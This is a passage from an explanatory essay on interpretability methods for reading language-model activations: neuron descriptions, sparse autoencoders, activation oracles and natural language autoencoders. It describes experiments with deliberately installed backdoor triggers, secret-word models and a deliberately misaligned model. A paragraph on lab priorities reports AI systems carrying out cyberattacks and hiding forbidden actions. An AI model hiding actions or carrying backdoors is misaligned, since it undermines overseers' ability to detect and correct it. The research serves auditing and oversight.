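This approach requires knowing the separate parts of an input and being able to change one without changing the others. That is easy when the input has 32 entries, but with a photograph or a paragraph we can again test only the properties we have thought of. Someone who had never heard of the past tense wouldn't think to test for it by comparing "Is the dog asleep?" with "Was the dog asleep?"

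A contrast can also isolate the right variable without giving us a good description. In the modular addition network, we could raise one number by 1 and lower the other by 1, find that the output stays the same, and conclude that only the sum matters. We could then increase the sum in steps of 1 and record the activation along one direction. The values would jump up and down, and we would still have to recognise them as a wave with frequency 42.

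### Leaving the recognition to stronger models

A language model may identify features that people cannot easily recognise, because it can consider far more candidate descriptions than a person can and draw on more kinds of mathematics. If we gave a capable model the activations of the modular addition network, it might well try a Fourier transform without being told to. Agents that test their own descriptions can also combine this search with designed contrasts.

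The choice of what to reward such a system for matters, though. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment with a model that measures how similar two images look. The model chose whichever new image looked most like one of the nine strong examples. Its choices matched people's fairly well in early layers of an image network, with an AUROC of up to 0.71, but less well in later layers.

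Klindt and colleagues also used the model to score directions by how similar their top images look to each other. This takes little effort and helps find directions that people can easily interpret. A direction that represents "an odd number of these four things are present" would get a low score, however important it was to the network, because its top images would look no more alike than random ones. If we keep only high-scoring directions, we will mostly find features that we could have recognised anyway. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a similar "streetlight effect", in which a field studies the signals that are easiest to detect.

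A stronger model can find features that people cannot easily recognise if we judge it by how well it predicts activations on new inputs, whether or not the examples look alike. But it still needs inputs that activate the feature, and some features stay inactive even on text from generators trained to activate them. It would also miss arbitrary tags unless it compared the tokens within each text as well.

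The model then has to output a description of the feature that we can understand. If it describes a wave on a circle, we can learn enough mathematics to follow the description and check it. If the model can predict when a feature will be active but can't explain it in terms we understand, we have a useful detector but know no more about what the feature is.

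## Why can it not be applied to every vector in a large network?

A network produces new activation vectors whenever it processes text, so nobody could finish interpreting them one by one. "Every vector" can also mean every neuron, or every direction that a sparse autoencoder has learned, and those are finite lists. Or it can mean every direction in the activation space, whether or not the network uses it. The table gives the counts for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers and a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions.

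| What we count | How many | Finite? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream vectors that occur | 32 per token, or 320 million for ten million tokens | only for a fixed body of text |
| Neurons | 14,336 per layer, or 458,752 | yes |
| Sparse autoencoder directions | as many as the researchers choose | yes |
| Possible directions | unlimited | no |

The set of vectors that could ever occur is finite too, because the model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and can read only about 131,000 tokens at a time. But the number of possible inputs has nearly 670,000 digits, so the model could never be run on all of them.

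Researchers set the number of learned directions before training, so we can infer little about the network from it. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model, one with 131,072 directions and the other with 2,097,152.

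### Describing everything on a finite list

Even the finite lists are too long for a person to work through. At five minutes per neuron, GPT-2 XL would take 13 working years and Llama 3.1 8B would take 19, or 38 if the person read the examples for each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. The 34 million directions that Anthropic's largest autoencoder learned from Claude 3 Sonnet would take 1,400 working years.

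Language models have made this much cheaper. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published prices for an early version of the pipeline that Paulo and colleagues later described. Describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Most of the saving comes from how the pipeline scores descriptions. Testing a description on five excerpts requires the scorer to read about 24,000 tokens by simulation, but fewer than 800 by detection or fuzzing. At the Llama price, the same work for 34 million features would cost about $29,000.

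In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fairly large open model. This cost about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 in total. For each neuron, they searched a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text for the excerpts that activated it most strongly. An explainer model then wrote 25 candidate descriptions, and a small model trained to simulate neuron activations scored them so that the researchers could keep the best.

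Trying many descriptions matters because most can be bad. In an example with five candidates for one neuron, four scored between 0.01 and 0.28. They mentioned technical terms, capital letters and reliability. The fifth, that the neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. The selected descriptions averaged 0.61, slightly better than the 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote for a sample of the neurons.

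Describing every neuron does not guarantee that the descriptions are correct. Choi and colleagues used only the strongest activations, and they sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to explain depended on weaker ones. Their database also supplied the description that left out "John" for the neuron that Shone and Dunlap studied. Still, the number of neurons is no longer the obstacle. Cammarata even argues that we can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

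Describing every vector that occurs would be impractical at the same prices. Even if each description cost as little as one of EleutherAI's, describing the 320 million residual vectors from ten million tokens would cost about $280,000. Ten million tokens is only about a hundred novels' worth of text, and every further hundred novels would cost about the same amount.

### Comparing ten million vectors with each other

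Many of these vectors are similar, so we can save work by grouping them first. If we take one layer and keep one vector per token, ten million tokens give ten million vectors. The number of pairs is

10,000,000 × 9,999,999 / 2 ≈ 5 × 10¹³

or 50 trillion. With 4,096 numbers in each vector, comparing all the pairs takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ multiplications and as many additions. That sounds impossible, but a current AI chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at full speed it would finish in under ten minutes. Storing the results would be harder, because at two bytes per pair they would take up 100 terabytes.

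The main difficulty is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of vectors. A trillion vectors would have 10 billion times as many pairs as the earlier example, and the same chip would need about 130,000 years to compare them. Current language models are trained on more than a trillion tokens.

Clustering avoids most of these comparisons. Rumbelow's exemplar partitioning produced a map with 5,796 regions. Assigning ten million vectors to those regions takes at most 5.8 × 10¹⁰ comparisons, about 860 times fewer than comparing every pair. If the number of regions stays the same, doubling the number of vectors only doubles the number of comparisons.

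An index does something similar for nearest-neighbour lookups. Suppose we divide ten million stored vectors into 3,000 clusters of about 3,300 each. To look up a new vector, we compare it with the 3,000 cluster centres, then search only the ten closest clusters. This takes about 36,000 comparisons instead of ten million. We may miss a near neighbour in a cluster we didn't search, but searching more clusters reduces this risk.

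Comparing vectors therefore doesn't make the task impossible. Missing neighbours are a much bigger problem, because no index can find a vector that isn't in the collection.

### Features too rare for the sample

Suppose a feature occurs on one token in ten million, on average. We would expect to see it once in a sample of ten million tokens, but the probability of not seeing it at all is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

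If a network had a million features this rare, about 370,000 of them would be missing from the sample, and most of the others would appear only once or twice. One example is rarely enough to work out what a feature represents. We need 30 million tokens for a 95% chance of seeing a given feature at least once, and about 157 million for a 95% chance of seeing it at least ten times.

This assumes that occurrences are spread randomly through the text, which is optimistic. A feature for a rare species of beetle might occur ten times in one article and nowhere else for a hundred million tokens. It still occurs once in ten million tokens on average, but a sample of that size has about a 90% chance of missing it. If the sample does include the article, all ten examples come from it, so we can't tell whether the feature represents the beetle, the forest where it lives or the author's style.

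More text solves this problem if we have enough compute to scan it. Finding a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens takes a hundred times as much text as finding one that occurs once in ten million, but we can search for all the features on a list in the same scan.

### How much text a close match needs

Whole activation vectors are harder to match because a good neighbour has to share many features. De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured how much a larger corpus helps. They took 486 vectors from layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B, at random positions in web documents. For each one, they searched for the 64-token passage containing the most similar vector, excluding the vector's own document. They centred the vectors before comparing them.

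The average similarity of the best match was 0.497 with 1.25 million tokens of text, 0.522 with 2.5 million, 0.546 with 5 million and 0.572 with 10 million. Each doubling of the corpus added about 0.025.

We can use this to estimate how much text we would need for a close match. If the gain stayed at 0.0251 per doubling, the number of tokens needed to reach an average similarity of t would be

10,000,000 × 2^((t − 0.572) / 0.0251)

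For a similarity of 0.9, this is 13 doublings, or about 86 billion tokens.

The gain per doubling can't stay the same forever, because cosine similarity can't exceed 1. Each doubling might instead close a fixed share of the remaining gap to 1, as we would expect if the vectors were spread evenly over a surface with a fixed number of dimensions. The gap shrank from 0.503 to 0.428 over the three doublings, or by about 5.3% each time. The two assumptions lead to very different estimates.

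| Average similarity | Tokens, if each doubling adds 0.0251 | Tokens, if each doubling closes 5.3% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 340 million | 950 million |
| 0.8 | 5.4 billion | 170 billion |
| 0.9 | 86 billion | 1.2 quadrillion |

The first number in the bottom row is easily attainable, since companies train language models on trillions of tokens. The second number is about 80 times the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3.1. The measured gains were nearly constant, which fits the first assumption slightly better, but three doublings are too few to predict the next thirteen. De Schamphelaere and colleagues don't extrapolate their results to larger corpora.

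How long the search would take is just as uncertain. Scanning ten million tokens for 512 vectors at once took about 54 minutes on an H200, a powerful AI chip, or 6.3 seconds per vector. At the same speed, scanning 86 billion tokens would take one chip most of a year, though a company with several hundred chips could do it in a day. Scanning 1.2 quadrillion tokens would take one chip about 12,000 years. Both estimates cover only one layer.

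Choosing more relevant text can help more than using a larger corpus. When the researchers repeated the search with 512 vectors from Hindi web pages, the best matches had an average similarity of 0.44 in ten million tokens of English and 0.79 in ten million tokens of other Hindi text. Getting the same improvement by enlarging the English corpus would take about 14 doublings, even if each doubling kept helping as much. Balasubramanian and Feizi's system improved for a similar reason when they added a small set of legal documents.

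If we know which input a vector came from, we can choose similar text to search, but we can't do this for a direction that belongs to no input. In another experiment, De Schamphelaere and colleagues made a direction for each of 334 concepts from AxBench by subtracting the average vector of 48 texts without the concept from the average vector of 48 texts with it. They then searched ten million tokens for the eight passages that best matched each direction, and asked a language model to pick the concept from ten options. The model was right 61% of the time with these passages, and 99% of the time with new texts written to contain the concept. The concepts were easy to recognise in suitable text, but the corpus often had no passages that showed them clearly.

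### Gaps in the dictionary

If we had a complete list of a network's features, we wouldn't need to search for neighbours of each new vector. We could describe each direction in a sparse autoencoder once, then look up the descriptions of whichever directions were active in a new vector. A finite list would then be enough to describe an unlimited number of vectors, just as u and v were enough for any vector in our two-dimensional example.

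The lists of directions that researchers have made so far are incomplete. The most ambitious early attempt was an autoencoder with 34 million directions, which Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations in 2024. Claude could name all the boroughs of London when asked, but the researchers found directions for only about 60% of them.

Whether a concept such as a chemical element, city, animal or food had its own feature depended on how often it occurred in the autoencoder's training text. The chance reached 50% when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning those active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million live features, so a concept needed to occur roughly once in 12 million tokens to have a 50% chance of having its own feature. For a concept that occurs once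 in a billion tokens, we should expect to need about a billion live features for the same chance.

It is hard to find every feature just by making the list of directions longer, because a growing share of them are dead, meaning that they never activate in a sample of ten million tokens. About 2% of the features were dead in the autoencoder with a million directions, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest autoencoder had eight times as many directions as the middle one, but only about four times as many live features. Some of the dead features may just have been rare, since a feature that occurs once in ten million tokens would be missing from a sample of that size 37% of the time. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They expected that finding them in every layer with the methods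 they had would take much more computation than training Claude itself.

Better training has since reduced the number of dead features. In the Qwen autoencoder with 2 million directions, every direction was active at least once in a billion tokens. But with sixteen times as many directions as the autoencoder with 131,072 directions, it accounted for only slightly more of the variance of the activation vectors, 71.1% compared with 70.4%.

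The extra directions may still have been useful. Both autoencoders used about 64 directions per token, which limits how closely they can reconstruct a vector, however long the list of directions is. A longer list can also replace a general feature with more specific ones without explaining more variance. For example, it might have a feature for each London borough where the shorter list has a single feature for all of them. We don't know how much of the remaining 29% is other features and how much is noise or structure that doesn't fit a sum of directions.

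A reconstruction can contain information about a concept even if the autoencoder has no feature for it. For example, the autoencoder might represent Lewisham by combining features for London, local government and places south of the Thames. Someone who read the descriptions of those features might guess the borough. But they might also conclude that the vector was about south London in general, and nothing in the list would show that it was more specific.

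Describing a billion features would cost less than a million dollars at EleutherAI's lowest price, but someone would first have to train an autoencoder that finds them.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team had an even more ambitious goal than a complete list of features. It aimed to fully understand a network's mechanisms by splitting the network into interpretable components and describing how they interact, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). The update says the team now focuses more on work that could improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

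One reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text are proving more tractable. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

Other reasons come from how models have changed. AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take, and Anthropic wants to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful for finding this out. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

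These are reasons to work on something else first, but they don't prove that a complete account is impossible. To learn why a model hid an action, an investigator needs to read only a few relevant vectors. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change in priorities a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

Not everyone agrees with this change. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field is still making progress towards full understanding, and cites recent work that finds simpler circuits that are still faithful to what the network does. It also argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. The disagreement is partly about how soon the results will be needed.

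### Every possible direction

Nobody can interpret every possible direction one at a time, however quick each description is. To see how many there are, suppose we choose enough reference directions that every possible direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with one of them. In two dimensions, each reference direction covers about 26 degrees on either side, so seven cover the whole circle. In three dimensions, each covers 5% of the sphere, so we need at least 20.

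In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, each reference direction covers less than

0.436⁴⁰⁹⁵ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴⁷⁷

of the space, where 0.436 is the sine of the angle whose cosine is 0.9. We would need more than 10¹⁴⁷⁶ reference directions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰.

The network probably doesn't use most of these directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in the top examples for random directions as often as for neurons, so describing every direction would also produce many convincing descriptions of directions the network doesn't use. But we can't ignore every direction that isn't already on a list, because training a model further can make it use a new one, and researchers often create directions themselves, as with the 334 concepts from AxBench.

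We can now get a description of every neuron, and of every direction in a particular sparse autoencoder, but we cannot interpret every possible direction. Nor can we interpret every vector the network produces if we have to search for close neighbours each time. In practice, we only need to be able to interpret whichever vector or direction we are interested in. A complete dictionary would let us do that for any vector the network produces, and a trained reader, which turns a vector directly into text, might do it without a dictionary.

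## Can a trained model read a vector without searching for examples?

A trained reader avoids a new neighbour search for every vector by doing most of the computation once, during training. The reader is a language model that receives many vectors, and training adjusts its weights until it can turn a vector into suitable text. It can then produce text for a new vector within seconds, without scanning a corpus. The decoder in *InversionView* was a forerunner, though it learned only to reconstruct the input that produced a vector. Newer readers answer questions about a vector, describe it, or write new inputs that reproduce it.

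### Answering questions about a vector

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activation vectors. Each reader, which they call an activation oracle, is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose vectors it reads. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each vector and then a question, such as whether the text has a positive sentiment. After the oracle's second layer, they add the vector to the residual stream at its placeholder:

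h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here v is the vector we are asking about and h is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so vectors from different layers are added with equal strength. If h has length 5 and v is (30, 40), the formula adds (3, 4). Like cosine similarity, this discards the original length of v.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

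- questions about the instructions that a model received before a conversation, such as what tone it should use
- yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true
- requests for up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the vectors' position in a text

The third kind needs no labels, so any text can supply it. Training took only ten hours on a single H100 chip for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

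Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on information that was not in the input text. They used versions of Gemma 2 9B that give hints about a secret word, like those Rumbelow studied. The oracle had trained only on vectors from the original Gemma, which had no secret, but it still named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model.

In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people. They gave the model only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food. Oracles for the three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but the oracles had never seen the biographies, so the correct answers beyond chance must have come from the vectors.

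The oracles could also interpret the difference between two vectors, although they had never trained on differences. The researchers ran the same harmless prompt through a model before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and subtracted one of the resulting vectors from the other. A second language model could usually identify the kind of advice, such as risky investments, from an oracle's description of the difference. This worked about as well as a specialised method that needs tuning for each task.

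An oracle gives an answer even when the vector doesn't contain it. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train theirs to express uncertainty, and they report that it often guesses wrongly.

### Learning from existing descriptions

Another source of training data is the descriptions that automated interpretability has already produced. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, used tens of thousands of sparse autoencoder directions with their labels. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which adjusts a vector before it replaces a token's embedding in the prompt:

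f(h) = αh + b

The adapter consists of one number, α, and one vector, b. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 4,097 numbers in total.

For Llama 3.3 70B, text that a language model wrote to fit the adapter's descriptions activated the right direction 70% of the time, compared with 50% for text written to fit the labels the adapter had learned from. On detection, the best adapter for Llama 3.1 8B only tied with the labels.

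About 85% of the improvement in training came from b, which is the same for every vector. The adapter therefore mostly learned how to get the model to write a label, and the vector supplied the content. These readers still depend on comparing examples, because their training labels came from such comparisons. If those labels consistently leave out weak activations, for instance, the reader will probably learn to do the same.

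### Rebuilding a vector from its description

For most activation vectors, nobody has a correct description to train on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem by training two models together. One writes a description of a vector, and the other is trained to rebuild the vector from that description alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must contain a lot of information about the vector.

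For a vector h and its description z, the loss is

L = average of |h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the rebuilt vector and every h has length 1. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − m|²)

Here m is the average activation vector. A score of 0 is no better than returning m every time, and 1 is perfect. If the average squared distance from m is 0.8 and the average squared error is 0.24, the score is 0.7.

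The second model learns by ordinary regression. The first learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries out descriptions and becomes more likely to write ones that lead to a good reconstruction.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and in some early runs they turned into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each vector. This warm-start gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

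The two models could still have developed a hidden code. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them on. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that Chalnev independently developed a closely related method, cycle-consistent activation oracles, named for the cycle from vector to text and back.

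### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

A description can help to rebuild a vector without telling us anything that the network uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its vector at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt a vector from each version and used the difference, Δ, to change the model's own vector at the line break:

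h → h + α|h| × Δ / |Δ|

The number α sets the strength of the change. When it was high enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment makes this explanation less likely. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a hint that even numbers earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions changed the situation they described, and this made odd answers much more common.

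These descriptions have also helped explain unexpected behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

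In a harder test, an AI agent had to find out why a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them.

The method takes about 500 tokens to produce one description, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

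### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false details, called confabulations. One description of a vector from the rabbit couplet wrongly included "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that is not in the passage.

The loss explains how this can happen. The source in the second example really is a set of Korean records, so naming it probably helps the other model rebuild a vector for text about Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence for this when they deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction most, followed by false claims related to the topic, then unrelated false claims. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction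 improved.

Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Anthropic therefore recommends reading the descriptions for their themes and looking for independent evidence.

We can check a description's claims about the input by reading the input, but we have no text against which to check a claim that the model suspects a test or plans a rhyme. The couplet experiment is one way to test such a claim, but it requires a new intervention each time.

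### Writing inputs that reproduce a vector

A reader can also write new inputs, which are easier to check. In November 2026, De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write text that activates a given direction as strongly as possible. They call it a maximally-activating example metamodel. The score of a text x for a direction v is

s(v, x) = the largest value of cos(v, hₜ(x)) over all tokens t

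where hₜ(x) is the original model's activation vector at token t, after layer 42. The direction can be an activation vector that occurred, a sparse autoencoder direction, or one that researchers made themselves.

The generator first learned from 8 million directions paired with matching text. In the second stage, it wrote eight texts for each direction, the original model processed them, and training favoured the highest-scoring texts. This stage needs only directions, without labels or example texts.

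To check an output, we run the text through the original model without inserting the direction, and measure the cosine between the resulting vector and that direction. If the cosine is high, the text produces a vector close to the one we asked about, regardless of how the generator came up with the text. A description is harder to check because a second trained model has to turn it back into a vector, and that model can make mistakes too.

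The generator can also mention things that the input only implies. One test passage described letters that stopped coming after a telegram, and a ration book in the drawer where a man's photograph used to be. It never mentioned war. Given the vector at the final full stop, the generator wrote a passage about a woman who "didn't speak of the war".

For activation vectors from ordinary web text, the best of eight generated texts had an average centred cosine similarity of 0.82. The best match in ten million tokens of existing text averaged 0.57.

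### Results on Qwen3.6-27B

De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared the generator with a natural language autoencoder for the same model and with a search through ten million tokens. In the first two tests in the table, a language model received up to eight texts from each method and had to pick the right concept or behaviour from ten options. In the last two, a method succeeded if any of its eight outputs contained the right word.

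| Test | Generator | Natural language autoencoder | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 334 concepts from AxBench | 95.8% | 92.8% | 61.4% |
| 119 behaviours, such as personality traits | 83.7% | 85.7% | 51.3% |
| The unstated theme of a short passage | 28.4% | 48.0% | 8.8% |
| The unstated middle step of a factual question | 50.0% | 81.5% | 31.5% |

The generator and the autoencoder did about equally well on the first two tests, and the small differences between them could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than corpus search. A single generated text was enough to identify an AxBench concept 93.7% of the time. On the last two tests, the autoencoder's descriptions contained the right word more often, but they were about four times as long.

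The researchers also tested the generator on 512 sparse autoencoder directions it had not trained on. For 89% of them, at least one of eight generated texts activated the direction. For about 30%, the best generated text activated the direction more strongly than anything in the ten million tokens.

However, strong examples did not lead to better descriptions. When a language model described each direction from generated texts, its descriptions matched only 38% of the new passages that activated the direction, compared with 71% for descriptions written from corpus examples. The descriptions from generated texts also wrongly matched fewer passages that did not activate the direction, so they were accurate but too narrow.

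One direction responds to reports of scientific findings. The generator kept writing variations on "The analysis identified dozens of known compounds", so the resulting description was mostly about that kind of sentence and had a detection score of 0.62. The corpus examples included findings about epilepsy genes and a cancer drug, so the description based on them was broader and scored 0.88.

This is probably because the training objective rewards the single best match, not variety. The generator therefore has much the same weakness as a list of top-activating examples. Choosing the most varied of its texts did not close the gap.

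### Correct texts that fail the check

The check is also less useful for some directions. De Schamphelaere and colleagues installed backdoors in Qwen3.6-27B, each of which makes the model write certain words after a trigger, such as "rage, hate, destroy" after "Norway". Each backdoor uses one fixed direction to detect the trigger and adds a second fixed direction to the residual stream to produce the words.

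The researchers gave the generator the second kind of direction for 32 backdoors with ordinary trigger words. On average, 85% of its texts contained at least one of the correct trigger words, compared with 2% of the texts from a large corpus search. The researchers tried each direction and its opposite and kept the better result, so a person who didn't know the trigger words would do somewhat worse.

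Surprisingly, these texts hardly activated the directions. Their best cosine similarity averaged 0.066, about the same as the best match for a random direction. Anyone who judged them by cosine similarity would have rejected them, even though the generator had got the words right.

A direction's effect on the output doesn't have to match the inputs that activate it, as with the direction that is active in texts about business but makes a model write about war. A high cosine shows that a text activates the direction, but a text with a low cosine may still be informative. Here, we know the texts were right only because the researchers had installed the backdoors themselves.

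### Does the answer come from the vector?

The most serious objection to trained readers is that their answers may come from their own knowledge rather than from the vector. A reader usually starts as a copy of the model it reads, so it has much the same knowledge. Suppose we give it a vector from the end of "17 × 23 =". The reader may recover the multiplication problem from the vector and calculate 391 itself, even if the original model had not yet calculated the answer at that layer.

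*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that a reader model can do well on a commonly used test without access to the activations of the model it is meant to read. It also found that the reader's descriptions often reflect its own knowledge of the world more than the other model's knowledge.

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested this by keeping the words the same and changing the situation. They gave Qwen3 32B pairs of maths problems, one complete and one with a necessary fact missing. In one pair, the complete problem gave the length and width of a swimming pool and the other gave only its area. They collected 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning about both versions. When they gave an oracle the vectors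 for these phrases, it gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

This suggests that the oracle mostly recovered the words, though the vectors at those phrases may not have contained the information either. In another test, whose result is harder to dismiss, they asked an oracle about topics that Qwen refuses to discuss honestly, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The oracle revealed censored facts, but it sometimes did so more readily when it received no vectors.

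In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the poor results to how researchers scored the answers. Oracles for Qwen often answer "No" to everything, even when they give "Yes" a higher probability in the cases where it is correct than in the cases where it isn't. On a test for sycophancy, where a model goes along with the user's opinion, an oracle's answers were right only half the time, but its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.83.

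Bauer and colleagues also improved the training data. They had a language model split another model's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, so that just recovering those words would help the oracle less. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They still describe the gain in capability as marginal and say the oracles hallucinate frequently.

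Asking the oracle the same question several times can filter out many of its guesses. On a test with secret words, single answers were right 47% of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers and accepted one only if at least eight agreed, 94% of the accepted answers were right, but about four cases in five got no answer.

The best evidence that readers use the vectors comes from tests where they could not have got the answer elsewhere, such as those with secret words and invented biographies. In another such test, Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" direction to a model's residual stream, which left its text almost unchanged. A language model that saw only the text did not detect the change, but the oracle detected it from the vectors. Readers can therefore extract real information from vectors, but a correct answer is evidence of this only if the reader could not have got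 it from the surrounding words or its own knowledge.

The generator's knowledge matters less because the original model produces the score. Even if the generator writes about a bridge just because bridges are a good guess, the text scores highly only if it activates the direction.

### What text can leave out

Text may also be unable to capture everything in a vector. A natural language autoencoder that explains 60% to 80% of the variance loses the rest, which may be important. In Lampinen and colleagues' small network, the hard feature decided half of the output but accounted for only 5% of the variance. If a description left out a feature like that, the reconstruction score would fall by only about 0.05, so training would only weakly reward mentioning it.

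A vector may also hold some information in a form that the reader cannot express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a backdoor's trigger as a possible example. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines similar blind spots in oracles, where the vector contains a concept but the oracle's answer leaves it out.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues reply that an example only has to contain a concept, so it doesn't need a word for it. A generator could therefore write text that activates a feature nobody can name, but we would still have to work out what the texts have in common. For example, a generator trained on the modular addition network might write sums whose answers are 0, 35 and 78, which wouldn't help us recognise a wave.

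Examples can also fail to show exactly what a vector represents. Sixteen of the installed backdoors used a three-digit code as their trigger. Given the directions that detect these codes, the generator often wrote text about numbers, but none of its 512 texts contained the right code.

### Rare features and features that depend on position

Most of the sparse autoencoder directions that the generator failed to activate were rare or depended on the structure of the text. In a larger sample of about 2,000 directions, it failed on 1.6% of those that respond to a topic and 4.5% of those that respond to a word. The failure rate was higher for directions that respond to structure: 25% for lists and tables, 34% for repetitions of earlier text, and 38% for templates, such as a standard page layout.

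Suitable text existed for the directions that the generator could not activate. These directions had been active a median of 2,760 times in a scan of about 61 million tokens. When a language model was given 16 of these corpus examples and wrote new ones, it activated 84.5% of the rarest quarter of directions. The generator, which was given only the direction, activated 62.4%.

Further training on the failures made things worse. In one attempt, the generator learned to activate 26 directions it had missed before but lost the ability to activate 304 others.

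De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that a single direction does not fully specify the context in which its feature is active. For example, a direction might respond to the comma after the third item in a list. The direction may be enough to show that a comma matters, but not that two other items have to come first. If so, a model trained to read vectors could not recover the full condition from the direction alone, however well it was trained.

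This would explain why examples help so much, since they show the context directly. If it is right, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders should have unusual difficulty with the same directions, but nobody has tested this yet. It remains a conjecture because the evidence comes from one generator and one layer of one model, and a different training method might succeed.

### What remains of the comparison

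All of these readers depend on comparing many inputs during training, but they differ in how much of the comparison we can see. We see the most with the generator, because it writes new inputs whose vectors should lie close to the query. These texts are a sample from the preimage, and we still have to find what they share. But the sample is less varied than one from a corpus, and it doesn't show which inputs have vectors far from the query.

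A natural language autoencoder compares the original vector with the rebuilt one, but it doesn't show us other inputs. An activation oracle gives only an answer, with no reconstruction to compare. With either method, we can't see for ourselves what varies freely among inputs with similar vectors.

We can check a trained model's reading of a vector by designing a few inputs to compare. If the reading is "the subject is John", we can compare the network's vectors on minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ only in whether the subject is John. This takes only a few runs of the network because the reading already gives the property to vary.
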